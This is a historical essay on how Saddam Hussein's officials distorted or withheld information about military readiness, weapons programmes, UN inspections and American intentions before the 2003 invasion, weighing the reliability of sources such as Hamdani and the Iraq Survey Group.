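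The restrictions on everyone else made honest reporting harder even for officers who wanted to be honest. The commander of the Guard's other corps wasn't allowed to talk to neighbouring units, so he sent out reconnaissance troops to find out where his own side was. An officer who doesn't know where the units around him are can't say whether the line will hold.

### The conference of December 1995

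Hamdani dated the collapse of honest reporting to a military conference on 23 December 1995, where he was the first of three speakers. He told Saddam that the gap between Iraq and the United States was growing, and that the Americans, who controlled the air and space, would see and destroy any new brigade Iraq built. He proposed replacing the heavy armoured forces with light infantry and fighting a guerrilla war, as the Vietnamese had.

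Saddam called Hamdani a mental hostage of American thinking. He pointed at the assembled officers and said that if Hamdani were right, these men would all be dead. Because they were alive, he argued, Iraq had won in 1991. The other speakers had planned to say something similar to Hamdani, but they became frightened and changed their talks.

About two days later the air force was due to give Saddam a major report. The air force had concluded that it would be finished by the end of 1996 because it lacked spare parts and training. According to Hamdani, its officers rewrote the report to say that the air force would be stronger by then. If that is true, it is a very clear case of information distortion, because the same people wrote down what they believed and then told Saddam the opposite.

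Saddam's officers had misled him about his air force, but perhaps not for long. The air force's commander said that about two months before the 2003 invasion, Saddam decided to keep his aircraft out of the war, apparently because they were too few and too poor to be useful. The Iraqis hid them in palm groves and buried some in the sand.

The Joint Center for Operational Analysis also judged Saddam's angry reaction to Hamdani "more theatrical than real", because Saddam himself was having his officers study foreign wars. In October 1995 he had asked senior commanders for a study of non-Arab struggles and told them to avoid propaganda books. In November the deputy chief of staff of Vietnam's army made a secret visit to exchange experiences. Hamdani proposed copying Vietnam a month later, so the idea is unlikely to have shocked Saddam. The problem was that an honest assessment implied that Iraq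 had lost in 1991 and that Saddam could have chosen a better plan, and nobody could say either in front of a roomful of generals.

If Saddam was only pretending to be angry, he still did himself serious harm, because the people who saw it believed him. He may not have realised this, because a leader who knows his anger is for show might expect people to stay frank with him in private, when they have just decided never to risk it again.

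Officers were giving Saddam nonsense about his army well before Hamdani's talk. In about 1993, the commander of the Republican Guard told a conference on the Gulf War about his perfectly camouflaged bunkers and his clever protection against American Pershing missiles, which the Americans had not deployed. Hamdani said that everyone started lying in 1996 and 1997, but that account is too simple and makes his own humiliation the turning point.

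We should be careful with Hamdani's accounts in general. He is the source for the conference, the rewritten air force report and most of what we know about the meetings of December 2002. In nearly all of these accounts, he either speaks up or watches others fail to. Saddam recorded many of his meetings, but the American team cites no recording of this one.

*Saddam's War* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2009), a later history of the Iran-Iraq war by the same researchers, has Hamdani as its main witness. It contains sixteen long discussions with him, modelled on the US Army's work from 1946 with German generals such as Franz Halder. That precedent gives some reason for caution, because historians have since criticised those generals for blaming Hitler's interference for defeats that were partly their own fault, and Hamdani compared Saddam's meddling with Hitler's. A reviewer in the newspaper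 Asharq Al-Awsat complained that some of the captured Iraqis had told the Americans what they thought the Americans wanted to hear.

The most vivid stories come from Hamdani, but people with no stake in his reputation describe the same habits. A former commander of the navy said that telling the truth "was not to your own benefit". A general in the air defence forces said that officers lied to one another from first lieutenant upwards until the lie reached Saddam. Some officers admitted to the Iraq Survey Group that they had misled him about readiness because they feared for their lives. Such admissions are better evidence than accusations against rivals.

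### Vehicles that would not start

Late in 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles would not move, and he told Qusay to deal with it. Republican Guard mechanics said they could repair the vehicles if they got the money, and Qusay provided it. When the work was finished, Qusay's representative found the vehicles in two rows of thirty-five, clean and freshly painted.

A second inspection was held to check that the vehicles worked. This time the staff had to find drivers and move all seventy to the other side of the park. None would start. Qusay then ordered that nobody tell Saddam, because he had already told his father that the vehicles were fixed.

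The story comes from one unnamed former official, and Qusay was not alive to answer it. If it is accurate, it meets the standard for distortion, because we know both what Qusay had found out and what he let Saddam go on believing. It also shows that distortion doesn't require much terror. Qusay had less reason than any other subordinate to fear for his life, and he seems to have been avoiding the embarrassment of correcting an earlier report. Another official said that people around Saddam had an almost reflexive habit of never contradicting what they had told him before. With that habit, an official who claimed success too early would have to keep claiming it.

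The second inspection is encouraging because someone thought of a test that couldn't be passed with just a coat of paint, and it worked at once. The man who had ordered the repairs learned the truth, but it went no further.

A surviving letter is firmer evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. On 8 November 2002 the defence minister, Sultan Hashim, wrote to Saddam that soldiers from two army corps had taken part in a large exercise called Golden Falcon. He called it the widest and most successful of its kind, and the letter also praised Saddam and cursed Washington, London and Tel Aviv. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found no sign that either corps had carried out any significant manoeuvres or field training in that period.

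The exercise may have taken place largely on maps, in which case the letter exaggerated it but did not invent it. Saddam was also unusually well placed to see through the letter, because even small troop movements often needed his approval. Perhaps neither man regarded it as a factual report. The same may be true of the routine reports in which units always rated their morale, training and equipment "good" or "very good".

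### The ring plan

In December 2002 some senior Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about the state of their forces. According to Hamdani, the president's secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, stopped them shortly before the meeting and told them to speak with high morale. "You must make him happy," he said. They then lied to Saddam. The secretary later told interrogators that members of the regime had habitually hidden unpleasant facts from Saddam, but others accused the secretary of helping to deceive him. Hamdani's account, if true, supports that accusation.

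Until then the army had a defence plan that its own professionals had worked out over several years. Regular army units would meet an invasion from the north, west or south and fall back on the great rivers, with Republican Guard divisions behind them. The planners didn't expect to win, but they thought the plan was the best they could do.

On 18 December the Guard's chief of staff showed the commanders a new plan for defending Baghdad, with Qusay present. On a wall map of central Iraq, four coloured rings surrounded the city. The innermost was red, with a blue ring about ten kilometres out, a black one about seven kilometres beyond that, and a yellow one for reconnaissance troops. Guard divisions would hold the north, south and east, while special forces and the Special Republican Guard would hold the west. When the Americans reached a ring, all the defenders would withdraw together to the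 next one on Saddam's order, until they reached the red ring, where they would fight to the death.

The officers saw several problems with the plan. It ignored the rivers and bridges around the city. It assumed that troops with little training could make a coordinated retreat under ground and air attack, which is among the hardest things an army can do. It also needed close cooperation between units that Saddam's security rules had kept apart. Saddam had not even let the army have maps of Baghdad. Hamdani protested that an army with an 82-year history couldn't fight like this. Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed the plan, so it would not change and the commanders now had to make it work.

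The Joint Center for Operational Analysis gives two versions of the objections. In one passage Hamdani alone among his peers objects, and in another several officers gently voice concerns, with Hamdani taking the lead. The second version seems likelier, and it is less flattering to him. Another Iraqi general thought the rings less absurd than Hamdani did. He said defence in concentric circles was standard doctrine at the Iraqi staff school, which had got it from the British military academy at Sandhurst. A senior member of the regime had talked about keeping units close to the cities as early as November 1995.

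The idea had a respectable origin, but nobody turned it into a plan. Sultan Hashim said that the presidency and the military staffs agreed that the cities had to be defended, but not on the tasks this involved. Ali Hassan al-Majid said that the planners met five more times before the war but tried to coordinate the defence at only one meeting, where they settled nothing.

The plan was Saddam's own mistake, and his subordinates misled him by keeping the objections to it from him. It isn't clear that hearing them would have changed his mind. When the division commanders warned him in 1994 that they weren't ready for the Americans, he told them that they thought about war in terms of losses, whereas he saw a "spiritual battle". That belief gave him less reason to care about an accurate count of working tanks, and his low opinion of American courage, which he held on other grounds, probably gave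 him even less.

### How Saddam's own checks failed

During the war with Iran, Saddam had often visited army units, talked to soldiers and asked commanders pointed questions. He later came to rely on written reports instead, largely because he feared assassination. Attackers seriously wounded his elder son, Uday, in December 1996. Saddam said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, for fear that the Americans would locate him. Vice President Ramadan sometimes needed three days to reach him. From 1999 Saddam was busy writing novels, and Huwaysh recalled that Saddam often came to ministers' meetings without having read the summaries his staff had prepared.

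Some bad news still reached Saddam, including word of the seventy vehicles. But he gave Qusay the job of repairing them and also relied on Qusay to tell him whether the repairs had worked. In the 1980s he might have gone to the vehicle park to check, but the fear of plots that had led him to choose docile commanders now kept him from inspecting their troops.

Saddam had many informers in his army. Each senior commander had to deal with at least five security organisations, and one official said that ideally one officer in five would be an informer. The regime sent new spies into units to report on the existing ones. After 1991 the Guard's own security office grew from a few people to the size of a battalion. It bugged telephones, recorded meetings and looked into generals' finances and diets. One officer spent six months in jail for telling a joke about it.

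Saddam kept the five agencies apart. A 1996 directive forbade employees of different security organisations to communicate with each other without an order from him or his secretary. This compartmentation, in which each office sees only its own part of the information, made it harder for the agencies to agree on a story. But they were mostly looking for disloyalty, so Saddam could receive five independent reports that a general wasn't plotting and still not know whether the general's tanks worked. The directive also left very few people able to put the information together, and one of them was the secretary who, in Hamdani's account, told generals to make Saddam happy.

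The spying also made it harder for officers to speak frankly to each other. Hamdani had his frank conversations only in a walled garden. He said he made sure every informer was in the room before a staff meeting began, including the ones he wasn't supposed to know about, so that none could report him for holding a secret meeting.

Saddam's other safeguard was the bypass channel, which let information reach him without passing through the usual superiors. Some of the more conscientious officials tried to get around timid or flattering bosses by cultivating a direct line to him, which pleased him because it gave him another check on the people in between. In the Special Security Organization, the powerful agency under Qusay's influence, some officers could routinely go over their director's head.

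*Regime Strategic Intent* describes the result as a corrosive gossip culture, and Ramadan agreed that it undermined good policy. The channels were open to anyone with a claim to make, including inventors selling hopeless weapons. Anyone who knew that a rival might be talking privately to Saddam also had a reason to give his own version first. A bypass channel helps if the leader can check what comes through it, but Saddam was giving up his best means of checking.

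In October 2002 the army's professional officers tried to get advice to Saddam through a man he trusted. Sultan Hashim, together with the army chief of staff and two corps commanders, met in Kirkuk with Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, Saddam's deputy in the party leadership, who was to command the northern region if war came. They tested the defence plans against various American attacks on a sand table and recommended changes. Al-Duri was a poor choice. Tariq Aziz said that when al-Duri reported to Saddam on another committee's discussions, he would guess what Saddam wanted to hear. Nobody knows whether he passed on the generals' advice. Two months later Qusay presented the plan for defensive rings.

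## False progress and concealment in Iraq's weapons programmes

Saddam stopped inspecting his troops but kept meeting his scientists. Although Iraq had not had an effective nuclear programme since 1991, he held regular meetings with the staff of its Atomic Energy Commission from 1998, according to the timeline in the Iraq Survey Group (2004) report. When he found out in about 2000 that they earned less than people in the arms factories, he raised their pay and gave them a bonus scheme, as Huwaysh, his minister for those factories, told the Iraq Survey Group.

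Saddam Hussein was generous to scientists and his army badly needed new weapons, so he was likely to hear a lot of promises. Some of his officials misled him about the weapons they were building. Others went on obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors after he had ordered them to cooperate.

### Weapons on paper

The Military Industrialization Commission ran Iraq's arms factories and much of its weapons research, and answered directly to Saddam. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil created it in 1987, and Huwaysh took over in 1997. Its annual budget grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in January 2003. It sponsored 40 research projects in Iraqi universities in 1997 and 3,200 in 2002.

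The commission's annual investment report for 2002–2003, which the Joint Center for Operational Analysis obtained, listed more than 170 research projects worth over 320 million dinars, in fields ranging from artillery to strategic weapons. A senior Iraqi official told the Americans that the commission's leaders were too frightened to refuse Saddam anything. He said that when Saddam ordered a weapon they knew Iraq could not develop, they told him it would be easy, then faked plans and designs when he asked about progress. Tariq Aziz called the commission's people liars who claimed to be making or buying special weapons so that Saddam would give them money and cars.

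Either motive would make this a case of information distortion, because the officials knew the truth. But nobody has shown how many of the 170 projects were fake. One accuser is anonymous, and Aziz was describing an organisation he didn't run. The commission also built some things that worked, including the Al Samud II missile, which flew successfully in August 2001 and went into production that December. Inspectors later banned it for flying about thirty kilometres further than the UN allowed.

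The armed forces felt cheated. A former commander of the navy said that he had asked for boats and that the commission had promised him missiles as well. It made the launchers, but the missiles were late because essential equipment was held up by "procedural delays". After two years the navy still had no boats, and the war began in the third year. A Republican Guard officer complained that the commission took large sums for secret weapons it never delivered, while the army could not get simple things. Sanctions did make parts hard to buy, so Saddam would have had trouble telling whether a late weapon was really being built.

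Some of the exaggeration came from inventors who went around the commission. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist persuaded Saddam to back a drone called Al Quds, meant to carry 100 kilograms. Huwaysh objected without success. The project never got beyond two prototypes, and Huwaysh called it an expensive failure. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam ordered the commission to pursue many such "pet projects", and the people proposing them had often exaggerated their technical merits.

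Saddam ignored good advice about the drone, and that error was his own. But he was not an engineer, and he had to choose between a minister who advised against the drone and an expert who supported it. The expert may also have believed in his drone, as inventors tend to.

Saddam sometimes accepted a disappointing answer. In 1997 he set up a secret unit whose tasks included building remote-controlled boats full of explosives to attack American ships. The Washington Times (2005), citing a late addition to the Duelfer findings, reported that he agreed to cancel the boats after his intelligence chief told him the goal was impossible.

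Huwaysh also claimed to have spoken frankly. By his own account, Qusay boasted to his father in late 2002 that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991, and Huwaysh replied that it was a hundred times weaker. Qusay was angry, but Saddam said nothing and Huwaysh kept his job. The story flatters Huwaysh, but if it is true, he was much less timid than his accusers suggested.

### What Saddam knew about the banned weapons

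The invaders found no weapons of mass destruction, and Saddam's scientists had almost certainly not fooled him into thinking he had some. None of the pet projects involved such weapons, and on this subject his officials seem to have given him accurate bad news. In late 1998 or early 1999, Huwaysh disappointed him by reporting that only conventional warheads were available for his missiles. In 2001 Saddam asked Huwaysh whether he had developed biological weapons, and Huwaysh said no. Around the end of that year, scientists told the regime's leaders that they could not produce weapons of mass destruction.

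*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the attempts to make Iraq disarm, quotes a recorded private meeting from 1998 in which Saddam worried that his colleagues might think he was still hiding chemical weapons and missiles. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them.

He was less sure what his officials might be doing without his knowledge. In about 2002 he asked Huwaysh whether there were any programmes he didn't know about. Huwaysh told the Americans that, as far as he could determine, nobody had restarted production. He also said that he had banned research that broke the UN's rules, but that some scientists had carried on with it in secret.

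### How officials learned to hide things

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It made the lifting of sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. Hussein Kamil advised Saddam to declare only what the UN already knew about. In July 1991 Kamil organised the secret destruction of large stocks of banned weapons. Iraq also destroyed most of the records of this, which left it unable to prove that it had got rid of its weapons.

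Kamil also seems to have misinformed Saddam about the inspectors. According to Saddam's secretary, Kamil told Saddam that the inspectors wanted to destroy factories built only for civilian use, when the factories could also serve weapons programmes. If so, Saddam's early hostility to the inspectors came partly from a false report. But Kamil was dead by the time the secretary said this, so he could not dispute it.

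In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began telling the UN and American intelligence what he knew. The Iraqi government panicked and decided to release its hidden papers and blame him for hiding them. Officials put 143 boxes of documents on his chicken farm and led the inspectors there. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them.

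The CIA later concluded that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, though, some of the information was new to the inspectors, which convinced them that Iraq was very good at hiding things and probably still had more to hide. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) reprints a passage in which the Iraqi nuclear scientist Jafar says, "One cover-up led to another, and another".

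Lower-ranking officials had their own reasons to keep hiding things. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a document about the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran, which had ended ten years earlier. Iraq feared that Iran would use the document to claim compensation. Husam Amin, who headed the agency that dealt with the inspectors, blamed the laziness of a brigadier who had more than an hour to hide it while the inspectors waited at the entrance. A court sentenced the brigadier to between five and ten years in prison. Any officer who heard about the sentence would have learned not to let inspectors find anything.

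Officials also hid things from each other. Amin's agency, the National Monitoring Directorate, was responsible for enforcing the UN's rules inside Iraq. It destroyed missile equipment that the Military Industrialization Commission had rebuilt in breach of those rules, including a 300-gallon mixer. The commission saw the directorate as an obstacle and stopped telling it about some purchases of equipment with both civilian and military uses. As a result, the directorate could not be sure what Iraq had, although it had to account to the UN for the country's weapons.

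### An order that people didn't believe

The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war and the Security Council had passed a tougher resolution. That month, the commission's scientists were told at a meeting that Iraq had no banned weapons and that they must hide nothing. In December Saddam told military and other senior leaders to "cooperate completely". On 20 January 2003 Amin repeated this to military leaders, and the commission ordered the heads of all state companies to hand over any banned weapons. Five days later Amin advised Republican Guard leaders to sign statements that their units had none.

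Leaders who expect people to obey don't usually repeat an order so often. Vice President Ramadan, who led the committee in charge of the inspections, said that factory managers were still blocking inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to. Commission staff did not believe Saddam had given up the policy of deception, and they were afraid to go against what they knew he had wanted. In early 2003 Ramadan had to explain the new policy in person. Huwaysh said he spoke for three hours at a mass meeting.

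The staff's fear was reasonable. Suppose a manager is 95% sure that the new policy is genuine. If he blocks the inspectors and the policy is genuine, he gets a reprimand. If he lets them in and it is a trick, he goes to prison like the brigadier. If he thinks prison is a hundred times worse than a reprimand, he should block them unless he is more than 99% sure the policy is genuine. The threats that had made concealment work therefore also made it very hard to stop.

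The staff also had good reasons to doubt Saddam's sincerity. When he asked the Revolutionary Command Council, formally one of the regime's highest bodies, how to respond to the new resolution, he began by ruling out reconnaissance flights, interviews with scientists and visits to his palaces. Ramadan eventually authorised the flights himself during one of Saddam's periods of seclusion. Ramadan said Saddam had put Qusay on Ramadan's committee as a watchdog because he thought the committee was conceding too much.

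Many members of the council were surprised when Saddam told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. If they hadn't known, a factory manager could easily have assumed there was something to protect. In February 2003 Huwaysh was still telling a security meeting at the commission that the inspectors wanted to use Iraqi scientists as tools, according to Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's uranium centrifuge programme.

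Ramadan had an interest in blaming overeager managers, since he was responsible for the inspections. The dated orders support his claim that the official policy had changed. It is less clear how far Saddam himself had changed, and his staff had to guess.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

The Duelfer Report gave what became the standard explanation for Iraq's behaviour. Saddam wanted sanctions lifted, so he had to show that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran to fear that he hadn't. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped the Iranian army in the 1980s, and he thought Iran was hesitating because the UN couldn't say what Iraq had left. He told his American interrogator that inspections could expose Iraq's weaknesses, and compared this to disabling a strong arm by striking the wrist.

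There is little direct evidence for the bluff. Ali Hassan al-Majid said that Saddam did not want to look weak, but added that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. A former minister of higher education who attributed Saddam's silence to ego agreed that he never talked openly about bluffing. The remark about the wrist could just as well refer to Saddam's bodyguards or air defences. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence for the theory. In the recorded meetings it quotes, Saddam and his advisers talk mostly about sanctions and the Americans.

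Saddam's silence about bluffing doesn't settle whhe was, since a bluffer would keep quiet, but his actions are better evidence. In February 2002 he said publicly that Iraq would not return to nuclear weapons. He then let the inspectors back in, told his officials to cooperate, and in March 2003 allowed the UN to destroy his Al Samud II missiles. If he mainly wanted to frighten Iran, it is odd that he gave up so much of the uncertainty about his weapons when Iraq looked weakest. He probably saw that Iran's uncertainty was useful to him but had not obstructed the inspectors to create it.

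Saddam's concern for his personal security better explains Iraq's resistance to inspections in the late 1990s. After Kamil's defection, the inspectors began to investigate how Iraq had hidden its weapons. This led them to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which Kamil had used for concealment and which also guarded Saddam. To investigate them, the inspectors had to ask to enter Saddam's palaces and learn how his protection worked. Iraq's intelligence service believed that all foreigners were spying on his security. Saddam could therefore have had a strong reason to keep inspectors out of a building even if it held no weapons.

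Qusay's orders fit this account. He told Special Security officers to hide his father's orders, papers about the family, staff lists and war plans whenever inspectors came. Officers kept the papers at home and returned them after the inspectors had gone. To an inspector waiting at the gate, this would have looked just like hiding a weapons programme. But this account doesn't explain what the factory managers did in 2003, because they weren't guarding Saddam.

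The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders faced a bind. Admitting more about their past weapons would prove that they had lied, while admitting nothing more would leave gaps in their account, and sanctions would stay either way. Principal-agent problems made this worse, because subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a 2023 Oxford talk on the months before the war, she added that any new admission would also have strengthened the case for invading. She thinks the regime had far more trouble getting its subordinates to cooperate than outsiders realised.

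The chicken farm is a good example of the dilemma, and Ramadan's speech shows the trouble with subordinates. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that the dilemma existed but says this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. It argues that Saddam stopped cooperating in 1998 because he had concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He had reason to doubt that the sanctions would end. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had said in March 1997 that she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift them if Iraq disarmed, and in October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy.

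This argument is convincing about 1998, but it can't explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors in 2002, a gap acknowledged in the study, or why his staff then resisted them. For those last months, Braut-Hegghammer's point about subordinates seems to me the most useful.

The bluff theory assumes that Saddam was using Iraq's behaviour towards the inspectors to send a message. By early 2003, much of that behaviour came from managers and officers who were following his old wishes, or what they took his wishes to be. Foreign governments that treated every obstruction as his decision overestimated his control. He could not correct their impression simply by changing his mind, because his own officials did not believe him either.

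Better control might not have saved Saddam. In April 2002, seven months before the inspectors returned, President George W. Bush told an interviewer that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go.

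## Saddam's belief that the Americans would not take Baghdad

Saddam thought Bush would probably stop short of invading. In 2002 he drafted a speech telling Ba'ath Party leaders that the United States would not attack, because it already had what it wanted in the region. Tariq Aziz disagreed and tactfully persuaded him to cut some of this. Saddam still made the same argument in public a month before the war, according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis.

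Saddam thought the worst he was likely to face was more bombing like that of December 1998. If ground troops did come, he expected them to occupy part of the south and stop. If they kept going, he expected the Iraqis to kill so many of them that the Americans would give up. If a report disproved one of these beliefs, he could still fall back on the next.

Saddam thought an invasion was possible. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he and his party regarded a full American invasion as the most dangerous threat to the regime, but he rated it very unlikely. He had also approved the plan to defend Baghdad in rings, which would have been pointless if he had been certain nobody would attack the city.

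### How Saddam judged the Americans

Most of Saddam's evidence about America came from public events. In 1987 Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked an American warship, the *Stark*. Saddam waited nervously for the response, which was a diplomatic note. In 1991 the Americans bombed Iraq for weeks before they risked a ground attack, then stopped without taking Basra or trapping most of the Republican Guard. They encouraged Iraq's Shia to rebel, then did nothing as the regime killed tens of thousands of them.

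In 1993 Iraqi agents planned to kill the former president George H. W. Bush during a visit to Kuwait. President Clinton responded by firing 23 cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service at two in the morning, when few people were there. The United States changed its policy in Somalia that year after losing 19 men in Mogadishu. In 1999 it fought Serbia from the air, and in Afghanistan in 2001 it left most of the ground fighting to local allies.

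Saddam could be selective about this record. In October 1994, when he moved two Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, four powers jointly warned him to pull back. On a tape from later that year, he mocks them for sending him a memo. He leaves out the tens of thousands of American soldiers who arrived in Kuwait at the time of the warning. He pulled back after they arrived.

Nobody had to lie to Saddam for him to believe that the Americans would not take Baghdad, though his ministers did repeat his conclusions back to him. In 1995 one minister told him that the Americans would answer any incident with air strikes, because of what had happened to them in Somalia. The minister was right about the next two confrontations, in 1996 and 1998, even though he sounds like a yes-man.

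The pattern broke after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Saddam didn't notice. On this occasion his ministers gave him good advice. They recommended that Iraq condemn the attacks and offer official condolences, because they worried that silence would link Iraq with al-Qaeda. Saddam refused because the United States had never apologised for the suffering of Iraqis under sanctions, though he let Aziz send private condolences to a few American officials.

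His subordinates did more to mislead him about the 1991 war. After it, Saddam ordered a series of reviews of what the army had learned, all based on the assumption that invading Kuwait had been militarily sound, so the officers had to find successes. One was the battle of Khafji, a Saudi border town that Iraqi troops seized in January 1991 and soon lost. Iraqi generals discussed it admiringly in seminars, and the army was still writing training manuals about it in September 2002. In 2004 Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had planned the attack himself.

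It is hard to say how much this flattery changed his mind. He had been calling the war a victory since it ended, so the reviews confirmed an opinion he already held. But they came from professional soldiers who had been there, and they went on for years. A frank review might have made him less sure that the Americans had stopped in 1991 because they feared casualties.

Saddam also believed that Iraqis were better fighters than Americans. He told Republican Guard officers that God had given the materially weak Iraqis the strongest personal qualities as an insult to America. He reportedly handed out copies of the film *Black Hawk Down*, about the fighting in Mogadishu, as a guide to beating American troops.

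### France and Russia

The Joint Center for Operational Analysis judged from Saddam's private statements that his faith in France and Russia was the most important reason for his confidence. Both countries had large contracts in Iraq and seats on the UN Security Council. Aziz said the contracts implied that the two countries would support Iraq on sanctions.

Here Saddam did rely on what his officials told him. On 4 October 2002 the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow wrote that friends in Russian intelligence had told him Putin was firmly against any attack on Iraq and would not accept a UN resolution that allowed one. Shortly before the war, the Russian ambassador in Baghdad told Iraqi officials that Russia, France and Germany had drafted a resolution to counter the American and British one.

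These reports were mostly accurate, since France and Russia did oppose the war. Saddam wrongly thought their opposition would prevent it, but the United States invaded without the Security Council's approval. Major General Keith Dayton of the Iraq Survey Group said that senior Iraqis had expected France and Russia to prevent the war or get it stopped once it started. He said someone had told them this would happen, but he did not say who. Russian officials may have promised too much, and Iraqi officials may have exaggerated what they heard.

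Aziz was less impressed with Iraq's friends. After the war he said that France and Russia had been serving their own interests, and that French support had weakened after Iraq began adding a ten per cent surcharge to contracts.

### Dangers closer to home

Saddam worried more about other enemies than about the Americans. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk, Kevin Woods said that he had asked senior Iraqi generals to rank the threats to their country and expected them to put the Americans first. They put the Americans last, after internal enemies and Iraq's neighbours. Sultan Hashim, the defence minister, explained that a man with a knife at his belly worries about the knife before a rifle over the hill.

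Saddam had reason to fear revolts, coups and Iran. According to one captured document, the uprisings of March 1991 left the regime in control of only one province. Several coup attempts followed, at least one of them involving members of the Republican Guard. Iran had fought Iraq for eight years, and in April 2001 it fired more than 60 missiles at a base of Iranian exiles inside Iraq. In January 2003, as American troops gathered in Kuwait, 200 senior Iraqi officers attended a conference on the danger from Iran's weapons.

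This ranking shaped how Saddam prepared for the American war. His officials spread ammunition among schools, mosques and private houses so that party militias could quickly put down a revolt. He refused requests from Qusay and the military to mine the Gulf and wreck the oil industry. He needed the oil to pay for the regime after the war, and he needed bridges and dry roads to move troops against rebels. He would have had less reason to protect them if he had expected to lose Baghdad.

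Saddam would have feared a revolt even without false reports, but his security services had an interest in feeding that fear. In 2001 one of them warned him that the name Pokémon meant "I am Jewish" in Hebrew and that the character was part of a Zionist plot against Iraqi youth. Its officers may have believed this, but officials whose jobs depend on finding plots tend to find them. So many reports of this kind would have made real dangers harder to pick out.

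### What his officials knew

Iraq's intelligence officers saw the invasion force arriving. The former head of military intelligence said he had attachés in Jordan, Turkey, Qatar, Yugoslavia and Russia. The one in Qatar reported 15,000 to 18,000 troops arriving, which Iraqi officers could check on the internet. They also knew that the Americans had stored equipment in Qatar and Kuwait for soldiers who would fly in later. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, in 2002 the army staff prepared a full study of how an American attack might unfold, and a military university ran computer models of one.

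Saddam received reports from his embassies on the American build-up, which, as one account of his last weeks before the war notes, was also on television. But the number of troops did not show what Washington intended to do with them. Tens of thousands had come in 1994 and gone home without fighting. Saddam could accept every number his attachés sent and still think that Bush was bluffing or would stop at Basra.

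To change Saddam's mind, someone had to tell him that the Americans meant to take Baghdad. The head of military intelligence said that, apart from Saddam and his inner circle, most knowledgeable Iraqis secretly expected the war to end in occupation. If that is true, they withheld their most important judgement from him. Aziz's attempt to edit the 2002 speech was the closest anyone came to a direct warning in this period, and even then he was careful.

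However, people can easily remember being right when they were not. When a debriefer asked the head of military intelligence what he had expected from the invasion, he said his service was more interested in Turkey and Iran. The air force commander said he had expected a repeat of 1991, with some operations in the south before the Americans went home. The director of the Republican Guard's staff thought the Americans would go to Basra and perhaps Amarah. These last two gained nothing by admitting they had been wrong, so their accounts are more convincing than claims of having been right. Much of the high command probably shared Saddam's mistake.

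Iraqi planners also thought an advance on Baghdad would be impractical. They sincerely but mistakenly believed that the Americans couldn't supply an army over 400 miles without opening the main roads, which ran through the southern cities.

### Khazraji and the 1990 tape

Officers who wanted to warn Saddam about America could remember that he had cut short and later dismissed Nizar al-Khazraji, the army chief of staff, after Khazraji predicted defeat in 1990. Saddam had invaded Kuwait without consulting him. Khazraji then presented two reports on the likely consequences at a meeting that September. He argued that war with America was now inevitable, and pointed to the huge gap in technology and the exhaustion of Iraqi forces after eight years of fighting Iran.

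This is the account of Khazraji himself, who later defected and had reason to present himself as the man who told the truth. Others remembered officials being less willing to speak up. Vice President Ramadan said that he and Aziz had expressed doubts about invading Kuwait, but only because Iraq wasn't ready, and others at that meeting didn't remember any dissent. An Iraqi brigadier recalled that no senior officer dared suggest withdrawing before the American deadline of 15 January 1991.

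Khazraji, Saddam's chief of staff, had correctly predicted defeat in the battle, but Saddam may have thought he was wrong. Iraq lost Kuwait and much of its army, but Saddam measured victory by whether he stayed in power, and he did. The next officer to predict defeat by the Americans would have had to explain why the outcome would be different this time.

In the autumn of 1990 Saddam also told his closest advisers why he didn't want his spies to interpret America for him. In a recording that the Joint Center for Operational Analysis quotes, he said that understanding America takes a politician's alertness, which intelligence officers lack. He had forbidden them to draw conclusions about it from the press and political analysis. He complained that when they couldn't find hard facts, they guessed from newspapers, which only told him what he already knew. He said analysis "is my specialty".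 He had used the same method on the Iranians, working partly by deduction and partly by "invention".

Saddam had a point that several agencies reading the same newspapers don't give a leader independent opinions. But under the ban, the agencies could send him facts about America but not their interpretations, and he was poorly equipped to interpret the facts himself. He followed the news through Arabic radio services and translations, and he told an American interviewer that he relied on films to understand Western culture.

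It isn't clear how long the ban lasted. In 2002 Iraqi intelligence was writing reports on studies by American analysts, including Kenneth Pollack's "Next Stop Iraq". It gave similar respect to material from Masonic organisations and the fringe American politician Lyndon LaRouche. Nobody knows how much of this reached Saddam. The tape is still the best evidence that his view of America was his own, because on it he explains that he didn't want anyone else's.

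### Reports from the front

On 15 March 2003 Saddam's government divided Iraq into four regional commands. Saddam had first done this in December 1998, when he feared that American bombing would set off a revolt, and had suspended the arrangement in 2000. A trusted party man ran each region, controlled almost all the forces in it and reported directly to Saddam, bypassing the defence ministry and the intelligence chiefs. This may have been a reasonable way to put down a rebellion, but in an invasion it meant that much of the news from the south came from men who knew little about war.

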